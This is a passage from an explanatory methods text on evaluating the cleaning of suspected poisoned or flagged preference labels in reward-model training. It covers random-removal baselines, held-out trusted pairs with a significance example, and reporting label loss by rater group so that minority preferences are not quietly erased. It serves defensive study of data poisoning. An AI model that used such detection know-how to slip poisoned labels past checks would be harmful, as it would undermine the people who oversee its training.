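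The natural comparison for removing flagged labels is removing the same number at random, with the same mix of topics. If random removal helps equally, the detector adds nothing. For down-weighting, the analyst can assign the same set of weights to labels at random. Both versions need several training runs because scores can vary by chance between runs.

The trusted pairs must be separate from those used to choose the thresholds, and there must be enough of them. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 of 1,000 trusted pairs, and the model trained on the cleaned labels is right on 60 of these. Its accuracy is two percentage points higher, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance about 6% of the time. Like the trusted pairs used to review a cluster, these pairs should cover any suspected target, and their labelers should include members of the minorities that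 the cleaning might affect.

Finally, the project should report how many labels each group of raters lost, by language, region, vendor and taste cluster where it has that information. A seemingly neutral rule can shift the average judgment, as in the earlier example of filtering inconsistent raters.

A minority group's share of the dataset can change little even when cleaning removes most of its distinctive preferences. Suppose a minority supplied 10% of the labels, and cleaning removes 28% of its labels and 8% of the majority's. The minority's share falls only to 8%. But if the group disagrees with the majority on 30 of every 100 labels, and the 28 it loses are all among them, only 2 of those 30 remain. The report should therefore count removals separately for labels that agree with the majority and labels that don't.
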